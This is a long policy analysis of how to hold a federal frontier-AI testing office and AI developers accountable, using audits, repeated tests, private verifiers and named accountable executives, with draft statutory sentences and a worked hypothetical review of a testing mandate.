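Outsiders can check the Director's work in several ways, and each is good at catching different mistakes.

| Check | What it can catch | What it will probably miss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by GAO | Skipped tests, staff shortages, unjustified secrecy | A badly designed test that the office ran as planned | Months |
| A second laboratory repeating tests | Careless work, results that depend on one team | A blind spot that both teams share | Weeks |
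| Published methods | Design flaws that outside experts recognize | Careless use of a good method | Varies |
| Licensed private verifier | Weak safeguards and poor practices inside a company | Problems that would cost the verifier a client to report | Six months between reports |

GAO works for Congress, so a Secretary can't cut its staff. But its audits can be slow. It reviewed the Pentagon's testing office from January to June 2026 and published its report 13 months after the cuts. It checked staffing records, interviewed officials and asked the Pentagon for comments on a draft. An audit that slow can't affect the release of a particular model, but it could establish that a Director had skipped a third of her planned tests.

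GAO is also well placed to check the classified annex. Its auditors could read everything the Director had withheld in a year and tell the public how many omissions met the standard in sentence (21), without revealing what they were. The law would also have to prevent officials from blocking that count. The Straits Times reports that earlier in 2026, defense officials blocked GAO's annual F-35 report for the first time in more than 20 years by labeling it "Controlled Unclassified Information".

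A second laboratory can test the model again, which auditors can't do. It can repeat a random sample of the evaluations instead of all of them. If the Director did careless work on 6 of 24 evaluations, a random sample of 4 would include at least one of the six about 71% of the time, compared with 45% for a sample of 2. The laboratory should draw the sample after the Director has signed her findings, so that she can't take extra care with the evaluations it will check.

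The two competent laboratories may still disagree because they set the model up differently or because the developer changed it between their tests. The developer should therefore keep the original version available. The second laboratory should also run some tests of its own, because repeating a flawed test would probably produce the same wrong answer.

The national laboratories could do this work, as could Britain's AI Security Institute if developers and both governments agreed. Whoever does it needs funding that the Secretary can't easily cut off. The Pentagon's testers lost access to their data for two months because an outside nonprofit, the Institute for Defense Analyses, held it under a contract that Hegseth's order interrupted. GAO has since asked Congress to consider whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data. An AI office should keep its own copy of every result from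 the start.

> (27) Each year a laboratory outside the Department of Commerce shall choose four evaluations at random from those the Director has signed, and repeat them. The developer shall keep each tested version available to the laboratory for one year after its release. (28) Each year the Government Accountability Office shall audit the Director's evaluations and the classified annex, and publish the number of omissions that did not meet the standard in sentence (21).

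Publishing methods is the cheapest check because experts around the world will look for mistakes for free. The Director can describe how she built the test, scored the answers and what equipment she used. She can publish a few sample questions and keep the rest secret. She can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full set of questions before testing begins. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the questions, but if she releases them years later, anyone can confirm that she didn't change them after seeing the results.

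### Private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on IVOs, its licensed private verifiers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed this approach in April 2023 under the name "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of meeting them. King argues that each verifier would build a track record and lose its license for biased or shoddy work. Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted the model across the country, says it gets its funding from philanthropists and takes no money from corporations, including AI developers.

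A verifier with continuing access to a company's records can also find out whether its staff ignore their own safety alarms, which the Director can't learn from testing one model for 45 days. And because verifiers work for private companies, a Secretary who wants fewer awkward findings can't lay them off.

The obvious weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the verifier. King expects competition to help, since no developer wants a verifier that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer may not want a strict one either. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so a verifier that loses one client over a harsh report could lose a fifth of its possible market, and the other four may learn why it was dropped. The threat of losing its license gives the verifier a reason to be strict, but only if someone in government can recognize a lenient report.

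The bill offers some protection. The Under Secretary would set rules on verifiers' independence, and according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, GAO would report every year on how independent verifiers are of the AI industry. But those reports would cover the whole market and might come too late to correct a particular assessment.

Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as the standard remedies. A drafter could combine them:

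> (29) Developers shall pay for private verification through a fund that the Director administers. The Director shall assign a licensed verifier to each developer for no more than three years. A verifier may not do other paid work for that developer during the assignment or for two years afterwards.

With so few developers, (29) could leave verifiers with too little work, and some experts would rather consult for the companies. (29) would also weaken the competition that King wants, because verifiers would no longer have to win clients. The Director could restore some of that competition by giving more assignments to verifiers whose earlier reports had proved accurate.

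Khan has a more basic objection, which changing who pays would not answer. She says verifiers would need agreed measures to judge a company against, and that neither those measures nor a meaningful pool of qualified people exists yet. She was discussing OpenAI's proposal, but her objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act. According to Trahan's summary, verifiers would have to judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, and the developer could hire the one that considers its precautions sufficient.

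King would presumably reply that competing verifiers will develop better measures over time. That could work if people could tell which verifier had been right. In financial auditing, a bankruptcy sometimes exposes a bad audit. But a verifier that was too lenient about catastrophic risk might look as good as a careful one for years, until a catastrophe occurred.

A government tester has no agreed measures either, but under sentence (26) she can say so, whereas a company pays a verifier to reach a conclusion. Khan also questions whether private verifiers are necessary yet. FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services, uses private assessors because there are too many services for officials to examine. Khan argues that with only about five developers to assess, the government could do the work itself, perhaps sooner and more independently, and that it already holds the classified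 information. She accepts that a mixture of government and private assessment may make sense as the number of models grows.

Using both a government tester and private verifiers may be sensible from the beginning, because a Secretary can underfund the tester and a developer can drop a verifier, but it is harder to do both at once. The Director could test the models while verifiers examined the companies. Each should receive the other's reports promptly. If a verifier found that nobody was monitoring a company's agents, for example, that would help the Director decide what to test next.

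## Naming a responsible executive inside each AI company

The Director and the private verifiers both depend on what a company tells them, and a company can give a false answer without anyone in it lying. Suppose the Director asks for the version of a model with its safeguards removed, and an engineer replies that no such version exists. Six months later a former employee reveals that there were two. The engineer had asked one team and believed its answer. The lawyer who forwarded the reply had checked nothing, and the head of research, who knew about both versions, never saw the question.

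Thompson's problem of many hands arises here too, inside the company. A law can reduce it by making each developer name an accountable executive, who answers personally for the company's compliance.

Federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a federal agency or obstruct its investigation. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission. He had hidden a data breach while the agency was investigating the company's security. But prosecutors need a person who knew the truth and hid it, and no one in the example above did.

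### Contact, certification and liability

An accountable executive could have any of three duties.

- **Being the contact.** The executive receives the Director's questions and gets someone to answer them. This costs the company almost nothing, but the contact can be a junior lawyer who passes on whatever colleagues say.
- **Certifying.** The executive signs a statement that the information is true and complete, and answers for what she signed.
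- **Taking reasonable steps.** If the company breaks the law, a regulator can penalize the executive for doing too little to prevent it, even if she signed nothing false.

A contact would have forwarded the engineer's wrong answer, but an executive who had to certify it would have had a reason to ask the head of research first. Under the third duty, the regulator could also have asked why the company had no reliable list of its own models.

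### Signatures on company accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

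Section 302 also makes the two officers responsible for internal controls, the procedures that bring important information to them, to keep them from protecting themselves by not asking questions. The officers must evaluate these controls and tell the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

Section 906 adds criminal penalties of up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison for executives who certify a report knowing it doesn't meet the requirements. If they do so willfully, the maximum is $5 million and 20 years.

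John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the Act in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but found only weak evidence that the Act was the cause. It is hard to tell how much the signatures contributed, because the Act also created a new regulator for auditors and strengthened audit committees, and the scandals alone would have made many executives more careful.

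One episode comes closer to isolating them. In June 2002, before the Act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the top executives of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their executives certified, and linked the gains to how hard the banks were for outsiders to understand. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found no clear share-price reaction among companies more generally. A signature may matter more when outsiders can see little for themselves, which is the Director's position with an AI company. But investors' reactions show only what they believed, not whether the accounts were right.

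The most useful warning comes from *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys. Before the Act, companies had increasingly raised their reported profits by adjusting accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay. After 2002 they did this less and instead changed the business to produce the profits they wanted, in ways an executive could truthfully certify, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward.

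If an executive must certify that an AI company has handed over all its test results, the easiest way for the company to avoid handing over an alarming result is not to run the test. The certificate should therefore also cover tests that the company planned and then dropped.

Prosecutors have rarely used section 906. The first chief executive they tried under the Act was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. He blamed them for the fraud, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later a judge in a shareholder lawsuit ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

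Prosecutions may be rare because the threat of prosecution deters executives, or because it is too hard to prove what they knew. The Scrushy case suggests that the difficulty of proof is at least part of the reason.

### Britain's senior managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped blame by saying they hadn't known about problems or that decisions were collective. Its proposal became the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms.

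A bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior role. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the person will manage. The bank also keeps a map of how these statements fit together, so that a regulator can spot a task nobody is responsible for.

If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulator can penalize the manager responsible for that part of the business, but only if it shows that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager, but reversed this in 2016 before anyone had faced a case.

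The regulators' evaluations have been favorable. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behavior. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found in 2019 that senior managers were generally clear about their responsibilities, but that many firms struggled to explain what misconduct would look like in their own business. Both studies relied heavily on what firms told their regulator about themselves, and neither could compare those firms with similar ones outside the regime.

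In the regime's first seven years, through April 2023, the regulators appear to have fined only two senior managers for breaking its conduct rules. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620.

Abarca's case is more relevant to AI. TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Before the move, Abarca had accepted the supplier's written assurance that it was ready. The PRA found that the assurance largely described what the supplier expected to do, and that Abarca should have questioned it. An AI executive would make the same mistake by accepting a testing team's statement that it expects the safeguards to hold.

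If the regime improved behavior, it may be because managers became more careful once they had to agree in writing what their job was. Fines were probably too rare to be the main reason.

In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to halve the burden of the regime. Firms would report changes to statements of responsibilities every six months instead of after each change, and would have longer to seek approval for temporary managers. The regulators aimed to settle the first changes by mid-2026, while others, including cutting the number of roles that need approval in advance, would require legislation. The proposals kept the basic duty to take reasonable steps, so the government evidently thought the paperwork was the problem. Six months would be too long for an AI company, where the responsible executive could leave between two releases. Reporting each change would take little work,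 because only one name would change.

### Aviation's accountable executive

American aviation rules focus more on what the executive controls. Part 5 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires airlines to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing hazards. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration extended the requirement to charter airlines, air tour operators and many aircraft manufacturers.

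Each company must name an accountable executive who has final authority over its operations, controls the money and staff those operations need, and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety. She signs the safety policy, reviews safety performance regularly, and orders action when it is poor. She may appoint managers to run the safety system, but they must report to her. Employees also need a confidential way to report hazards without fear of punishment.

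The FAA's Part 5 rules set no special penalty for the accountable executive. They rely on her having the authority to ground an aircraft or hire more mechanics, so she can't claim that somebody else refused her the money. A chief safety officer at an AI company who can only advise the chief executive would not qualify under the same standard.

Accidents on large airlines were already so rare that it is hard to tell how much this role has helped. Boeing had voluntarily adopted a safety management system before manufacturers were required to have one. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under an act of Congress found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other employees on safety culture. Employees also doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Adopting such a system therefore does not guarantee that senior managers will hear about problems.

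An AI law could borrow the test of control:

> (30) Each developer of a frontier model shall name an accountable executive who has final authority over the release of its models and controls the staff, money and computing needed to comply with this Act. If the post is empty, the chief executive holds it. The developer shall report any change to the Director within 5 days.

At most AI companies, the responsible official would be the chief executive. This is inconvenient for chief executives, but they can delegate the work as long as they remain accountable for it.

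### What AI rules ask for now

No American AI law or current bill examined here requires a company executive to certify safety information. Most hold the company as a whole responsible.

| Rule | Named contact? | Does an executive certify? | Is an executive personally liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, plus two substitutes | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Unclear | Apparently not | Apparently not |
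| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, plus two substitutes | No, but outside assessors do | Only for willfully defying an emergency order |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but executives receive set roles | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No | No |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Senior staff responsible for compliance | Yes | Early versions threatened perjury charges |

SB 1047 went furthest. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an April version of the bill, would have created a state Frontier Model Division to review annual certification reports from developers. Early versions required certification under penalty of perjury. Legislators later removed that penalty, but the bill they passed still required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and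 convened a working group, whose report preceded SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

SB 53 requires no such signature. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe their "internal governance practices" but names no individual. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could try to use that exception for the engineer's answer about the missing model, since he believed it and had asked someone.

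The same law makes it harder for leaders to claim they didn't know about dangers. Large developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer accused in a report doesn't receive it. But the law doesn't require any particular officer to act on the reports.

New York's amended RAISE Act, Senate bill *S. 8828*, requires large developers to name a contact "responsible for receiving inquiries" and two substitutes. The attorney general can seek penalties from the developer, not the contact, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

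New York could probably require executives to sign AI developers' disclosure statements without passing a new law. The RAISE Act lets its oversight office, inside the Department of Financial Services, decide the form and content of each statement. The department already requires similar signatures on the annual cybersecurity filing from the banks and insurers it licenses. The highest-ranking executive and the security chief must both sign either a certificate of compliance or an admission that the company did not comply. An AI developer might argue, however, that the office can ask only for information.

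Illinois relies more on outside auditors. SB 315 is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as modeled substantially on those of California and New York. Large developers must also file disclosures, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes as covering ownership and business information. None of these accounts suggests that an executive must certify anything.

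The FRONTIER Act requires a compliance auditor to assess whether the developer has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its safety framework, but the U.S. House of Representatives text never directly requires the developer to designate any. The lead partner at an IVO must certify that the IVO's assessment is accurate and omits nothing material, but no executive has to certify the company records the partner relies on.

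Under the bill, an executive who willfully directs a violation of an emergency order could go to prison for 10 years. But she would face no personal penalty if her company carelessly gave the government wrong information and the Secretary therefore never issued an order.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the British map of responsibilities. Companies that sign its safety chapter make the executives who run the relevant parts of the business responsible for managing systemic risks. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and cannot also run a core business. A board committee or independent body oversees both. The Code is voluntary and sets no personal penalties for these people. Separately, the AI Act requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, but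 that representative can be a company.

The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar structure in much less detail. Its signatories promised to "empower an internal team" to check their controls, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An independent board committee would receive reports from that team and from the outside auditors, and make sure the company fixed any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Company leaders signed the accord, but none of them has to state later that the company kept its promises.

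### Paperwork

A cautious executive will first ask everyone below her to sign something. Each team then collects evidence to support its signature, and people who should be testing models spend their time on forms.

Sarbanes-Oxley gives some support for this worry. Section 404 requires managers to assess their internal controls every year. The SEC had predicted an average cost of about $91,000 per company, but a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International put the first-year average at $4.36 million. The survey covered mostly large companies, section 404 requires much more than a signature, and costs later fell. Still, an AI law that required an executive to certify that a model was "safe" would probably produce thousands of pages of documentation, because she could never be sure she had enough.

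The law should require the company to report a few facts that the responsible executive can check, and let it submit documents it already has. SB 53, for example, lets developers meet its reporting duty with a "system card", the document companies usually publish with a new model.

> (31) The accountable executive shall sign each submission under sentence (9) and certify that, after reasonable inquiry, she believes it is accurate and complete. She shall list known gaps, tests that the developer planned but did not run, and unresolved objections from its safety staff. She may attach existing documents.

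In the opening example, an executive who had asked only one engineer about the missing model would have had trouble calling that a "reasonable inquiry." The list of dropped tests addresses the problem that Cohen, Dey and Lys found, although a company could still avoid planning an awkward test. The Director can look for such omissions by comparing developers' plans.

### Bad news

Personal liability can also make an executive less willing to hear about problems or report them. If she learns in March that a certificate she signed in January was wrong, she can't tell the Director without admitting her own error. Her staff may soften what they tell her, or send it through lawyers so that the company can claim it is confidential. As a result, the Director could know less than before the law made an executive responsible.

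Section 302's answer is to make executives responsible for the flow of information as well as its accuracy. Aviation adds confidential reporting by employees. The law can also make a prompt correction the safest choice:

> (32) An executive who corrects a certificate within 72 hours of learning that it is wrong is not personally liable for the error, unless she knew of it when she signed. (33) An employee may report an error or omission directly to the Director. The developer may not punish the employee or try to identify one who reports anonymously.

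An executive could abuse (32) by signing carelessly and correcting the mistakes later. The annual report could discourage this by listing each developer's corrections and how long after the original certificate they arrived. Sentence (33) gives the executive less reason to keep quiet, because she can't know whether an employee has already told the Director. The Staley case shows why (33) needs its last clause.

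### Scapegoats

A company could choose an executive it considers expendable, let others make the decisions, and dismiss her when something goes wrong. The regulator would collect its fine and the inquiry might end there, as Thompson warned can happen when leaders take the blame.

The finance and technology cases show this risk is real. The PRA fined Abarca, TSB's technology chief, over the failed move but announced no fine against the bank's chief executive or board. His fine was about one six-hundredth of the £48.65 million that TSB paid. At Sullivan's sentencing, the judge said that Uber's former chief executive, whom prosecutors had not charged, was just as culpable.

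Sentence (30) helps because a company can't name someone who lacks authority over releases. But a board can still overrule her, and so can a parent company, such as the one that owns Google DeepMind. The law should record that in the same way that it makes the Secretary answer the Director's finding in writing:

> (34) If a board or parent company overrules the accountable executive on a matter under this Act, those responsible shall sign a record of the decision and send it to the Director within 5 days. Naming an accountable executive does not reduce anyone else's liability.
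>
> (35) If the developer violates this Act, the accountable executive is liable for a civil penalty only if the government shows that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take.

Under (35), an executive who built a sensible system but whose subordinate deceived her would pay nothing, while one who never asked whether the company kept a list of its models could pay a penalty even if nobody could prove she knew about the missing version. A court or regulator would have to decide what counts as reasonable at an AI company. The first few executives to face a case would have little guidance, which would be unfair to them. The Director could reduce that unfairness by publishing examples before any penalty applies.

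Congress could leave out (35) and keep the rest. The evidence for personal penalties is weaker than the evidence for clear responsibilities, and the penalties might deter good people from taking the job. But without (35), an executive could certify every submission honestly and still run a company that ignored the Director between releases. A reasonable compromise is to start with certification and add (35) after two years, once executives have seen which failures the Director complains about.

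This approach wouldn't work well against a foreign developer such as Z.ai, because American officials can't easily fine its executives. The law could require foreign developers to name a representative in the United States, as the EU does. But a company that only publishes weights online and sells nothing in the country would have little reason to comply.

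## Judging whether a mandate is working

A Director could sign every finding on time for three years while developers released the same models they would have released anyway. Someone outside her office, at GAO, on a committee's staff or at a university, has to check whether the work changes anything. The closest guide is a group of earlier American mandates that told federal agencies to plan for AI and disclose their own uses of it. Those tasks are much easier than testing frontier models, but researchers counted what the agencies did.

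### Forty-five requirements

In the fall of 2022, Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked how far agencies had carried out the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders, from 2019 and 2020 (*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, 2023). The researchers divided the three texts into 45 required actions and searched public sources for evidence of each, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was ambiguous.

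The researchers could confirm that agencies had carried out about 27% of the actions. (Their text gives the number as 11, but their percentages fit 12.) Agencies had failed to carry out seven. The researchers couldn't tell for most of the others, more than half of all the actions.

The statute set deadlines for four of its requirements, and agencies had met none of them. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, was supposed to create a job category for AI specialists by July 2022. OMB was supposed to issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021. It didn't, so other agencies had nothing to base their own plans on when those were due in April 2022. Both offices had sole responsibility for their task and a deadline, so naming one responsible office and setting a date is not enough to ensure the work gets done on time.

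The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for AI. By November 2022, a year and a half after the deadline, 5 of 41 had done so. A reviewer who only counted plans would give the Energy Department, which wrote "None" in every section, the same credit as the health department, which listed 11 laws that let it regulate AI and four actions it intended to take.

The 2020 order told agencies to list the ways they used AI, and 168 of 220 had no list. Some of them may have used no AI, so the researchers checked an earlier study that had identified 49 agencies using it. Nearly half of those, 23, had published no list. The housing department said it had no relevant uses, although the earlier study had found some. Customs and Border Protection left out a facial recognition system that it describes on its own website. The researchers could find these gaps only because the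 earlier study gave them a list that the agencies hadn't written.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI summarized the first version of this work in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), which says the results suggest "a leadership vacuum and capacity gap". The researchers also blamed vague wording. They asked a member of the committee that decided which agencies had to write plans, and got no answer.

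The researchers did not measure leadership separately from staff or money, so they inferred its share of the blame. All but one of the agencies that posted a list after the research was published were among the 24 large departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, over whose finances OMB has extra authority. This gives some support to the idea that pressure from the top works, but these agencies also have the most staff, and the researchers had just embarrassed them in public. Agencies may also have expected the 2020 order not to last, since President Trump signed it in December of that year, after losing the election.

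### The 2023 order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 contained 150 requirements. It defined tasks more clearly than the earlier orders, assigned them to particular agencies and set short deadlines for many of the tasks. After 90 days the White House said agencies had completed all 21 requirements due by then.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) counted a requirement as complete only if there was evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheet. By that standard, agencies had completed 11 of the 21 requirements and made progress on eight. The researchers found no conclusive evidence for the other two, one of which involved an AI working group that the White House said the Transportation Department had set up.

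Stanford HAI also gave a success rate of 90%, which includes the eight requirements in progress. Counting work in progress is fair for a long-term task such as recruiting AI specialists, but an evaluation that is half finished when the model comes out shouldn't count as done.

At 180 days, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 49 of the 69 requirements (71%) that the White House said agencies had completed on time. The other 20 may also have been completed on time. Homeland Security, for example, had good reason not to publish its assessments of how AI might endanger power grids and other infrastructure.

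GAO reached a more favorable result. It chose 13 management and hiring requirements due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. These requirements may have been easier to meet, but GAO can also ask for agency records that a university can't see, which is a good reason to have both kinds of reviewer.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal website. OMB also replaced its guidance for agencies with two new memoranda, according to GAO. The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name with new priorities. Stanford stopped updating its tracker, so nobody could carry out a three-year review.

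The 2023 executive order got agencies moving faster than the 2020 Act had, but the next President could revoke it alone. A statute would have been harder to undo, because only Congress could have repealed it.

The next administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, would be harder to review in this way, because a reviewer can't say that an agency is late where the plan names neither an agency nor a date. In a preliminary analysis, Stanford HAI found that many of the plan's provisions lacked clear timelines, responsible agencies and funding.

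### Chief AI Officers

OMB's March 2024 guidance was a more direct test of making one official responsible. It gave each agency 60 days to appoint a Chief AI Officer, who would promote the agency's use of AI and manage the risks. At the deadline, OMB told Axios (2024) that all 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act had appointed one, as had dozens of smaller agencies.

In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), Wang, Suzgun and colleagues checked again that October and found that 80 of 266 agencies had publicly named an officer, including 33 of the 35 largest. But 71 of these officers (89%) also held another post, most often chief information officer. Only one agency, the Justice Department, had brought in someone from outside government.

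The guidance let agencies give the role to an existing official, as long as that person had significant expertise in AI. Some officers told the researchers this was practical because the deadline was short, budgets were small and an insider already knew the agency's systems. Officers at larger agencies saw more value in a full-time post because questions from Congress and the press took up so much time. One interviewee thought the council of Chief AI Officers knew too little about AI.

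The guidance also required each agency to publish a plan for following it. By October, 30 of the 35 largest agencies (86%) had published one or declared that they used no AI, compared with 12% for the plans under the 2019 order. But many of the plans lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies that published one, 37 mentioned a governing body for AI, but only 14 explained how that body would achieve its aims. Twenty-five had internal guidance on generative AI, and nine explained how their safeguards for it would work.

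About two thirds of agencies requested no money specifically for AI in their 2025 budgets. Excluding the Defense Department, which requested $435 million, those that did ask requested an average of $270,000 for their officers' staff and operations. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded".

OMB's replacement guidance of April 2025 kept the officers but put more emphasis on getting agencies to use AI. GAO has since described the current requirements and the groups that oversee them, but it did not set out to measure whether agencies comply, so there is no later figure to compare with the 89%.

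### What the comparison can show

The rise from 12% to 86% is large, even though the two figures cover different groups of agencies. The earlier figure covers 41 agencies, including small independent regulators. The later figure covers only the largest agencies, and falls to 64% if smaller ones are included.

But the named officers arrived along with a White House council on AI, an OMB template for the plans and far more public interest in the technology. Congress had also held hearings after the first Stanford study. Any of these could have produced much of the rise, and nobody can separate their effects with so few mandates to compare.

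Money probably explains little of it, because most agencies asked for none. But a plan costs little to write, whereas an evaluation needs skilled people and a lot of computing. The example of the Chief AI Officers therefore doesn't show that an official responsible for testing can do without a budget.

The cases suggest which tasks agencies find easy. Agencies appointed people quickly and published documents that outsiders were looking for, but they were much less likely to hire specialists or explain how their safeguards would work. A reviewer should expect the same from an AI testing office and give little credit for an appointment or a plan.

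### Reviews at 90 days, one year and three years

The reviewer should make her own list of model releases from developers' announcements before asking the Director for anything. She should also follow Stanford's rule and count a task as done only if evidence other than the Director's own statement supports it.

| Review | Documents to ask for | Signs of real work | Signs of work on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
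| 90 days | The Director's appointment letter and other posts; staff at work and their clearances; requests for access and the replies; test plans | A plan that predates the tests; a written complaint about missing access; a first signed finding | An acting official with another full-time job; a strategy and a committee but no tests; a definition of "major modification" that excludes most updates |
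| One year | The annual report; draft findings and developers' replies; the Secretary's answers; records of changes to models | A test that changed or delayed a release; a published disagreement | On-time reports with no findings; narrower definitions; recommendations that developers had already adopted |
| Three years | The second laboratory's results; GAO audits; incident reports; budgets and staffing for every year | New tests that replace outdated ones; public corrections; work that continued under a new Director | The same untested dangers every year; a growing classified annex; reports that no committee has asked about |

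At 90 days the office will have finished few evaluations, so the reviewer should mostly check whether the Director is able to start. An acting official is a warning sign but not proof of neglect. The reviewer should ask how many hours a week the acting official spends on evaluations and who makes decisions the rest of the time.

After one year, the reviewer can trace a few findings. She might take the three most serious and two at random, and write down when the Director sent each one, when the developer changed the model and when the model came out. A change is good evidence that the mandate is working if it came after the finding and the developer's earlier plans don't mention it. The reviewer should ask both the developer's engineers and the Director what prompted each change, because both organizations may want to take credit.

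Even if no release changed, the tests may have done some good. A developer that knows a test is coming may fix problems beforehand, and the Director's files won't show it. A sharp improvement in the developer's own test results just before it handed over the model might be evidence of such fixes.

A year without findings could mean that every model was safe or that the office missed dangerous abilities. To judge which is more likely, a reviewer can look at the office's trials on models with known dangerous abilities. If the evaluators caught only 3 out of 10, a year without findings is weak evidence of safety.

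After three years, the second laboratory will have repeated 12 evaluations, and it will be clear whether some of the findings were right. The reviewer should also ask what would remain if the next President ignored the law. A library of tests and a trained staff would still be useful to a later Director, as CAISI's staff were after the 2023 order ended.

### A mandate after two years

Suppose a Director has run an evaluation office for 17 months under the invented mandate and then resigns. The head of another Commerce office fills in for the remaining seven months while keeping his own job. A reviewer collects these figures:

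| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases on the reviewer's list | 20 | 26 |
| Releases the office counted and evaluated | 20 | 18 |
| Evaluations finished on time | 14 | 18 |
| Evaluations that found a danger or weak safeguards | 6 | 2 |
| Releases that changed because of a finding | 3 | 1 |
| Published disagreements with developers | 4 | 0 |
| Missed problems in the four evaluations repeated by a second laboratory | 0 | 2 |
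| Evaluators at work | 13 | 12 |
| Budget | $8 million | $8 million |

Measured against the reviewer's full list of releases, the office's on-time rate fell slightly, from 70% to 69%. The office announces a rise from 70% to 100%, but in the second year it stopped counting updates that give an existing model new tools, which excluded eight releases.

Neither comparison is quite fair. The reviewer decides that five of the eight releases were small fixes that didn't need testing. The other three let models work unattended for days, which plainly called for an evaluation. She excludes the five fixes, along with two similar ones from the first year that were both evaluated on time. The on-time rate then rises from 67% (12 of 18) to 86% (18 of 21), so the office did get faster, though by less than it said.

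The quality of the work is more worrying. Findings fell from six to two, and both of the second year's findings came before the Director left. The acting official signed 11 evaluations, none of which reported a problem. The fall could still be due to chance or safer models.

He also signed both evaluations in which the second laboratory found something the office had missed. Four repeats are a small sample, but the office probably missed problems in more than two of its 18 evaluations that year. If it had missed problems in only two, a random sample of four would have included both of them about 4% of the time (120 of 3,060 possible samples).

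The reviewer then reads the drafts. In two of the acting official's 11 evaluations, the staff's draft described a danger that the signed finding left out, and nobody had run another test between the draft and the finding. This may also explain why there were no disagreements to publish.

A shortage of money is an unlikely cause, because the budget stayed the same and the office lost only one evaluator while doing fewer evaluations. Her verdict might read:

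The mandate worked in its first year, when three releases changed because of the office's tests, but it has mostly produced paperwork since the Director left. In that time, the office has reported no dangers, missed at least two, and dropped two that its own staff had described. Congress should keep the mandate and press for a permanent Director. The office should repeat the 11 evaluations that the acting official signed and test the three models it left out. We are about 80% confident, but would be less so if the second laboratory used methods that did not exist when the office ran its tests.

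The reviewer can't conclude that losing the named Director caused the decline. The acting official had less time and may have known less about AI, and the Secretary may have wanted fewer findings no matter who was in charge.

### Separating the name from the money

A better study would vary the name and the money separately, across many offices. OMB could do this the next time it gives agencies a new duty to test the AI systems they use. Suppose the duty covers 80 agencies, and OMB assigns them to four groups by lottery:

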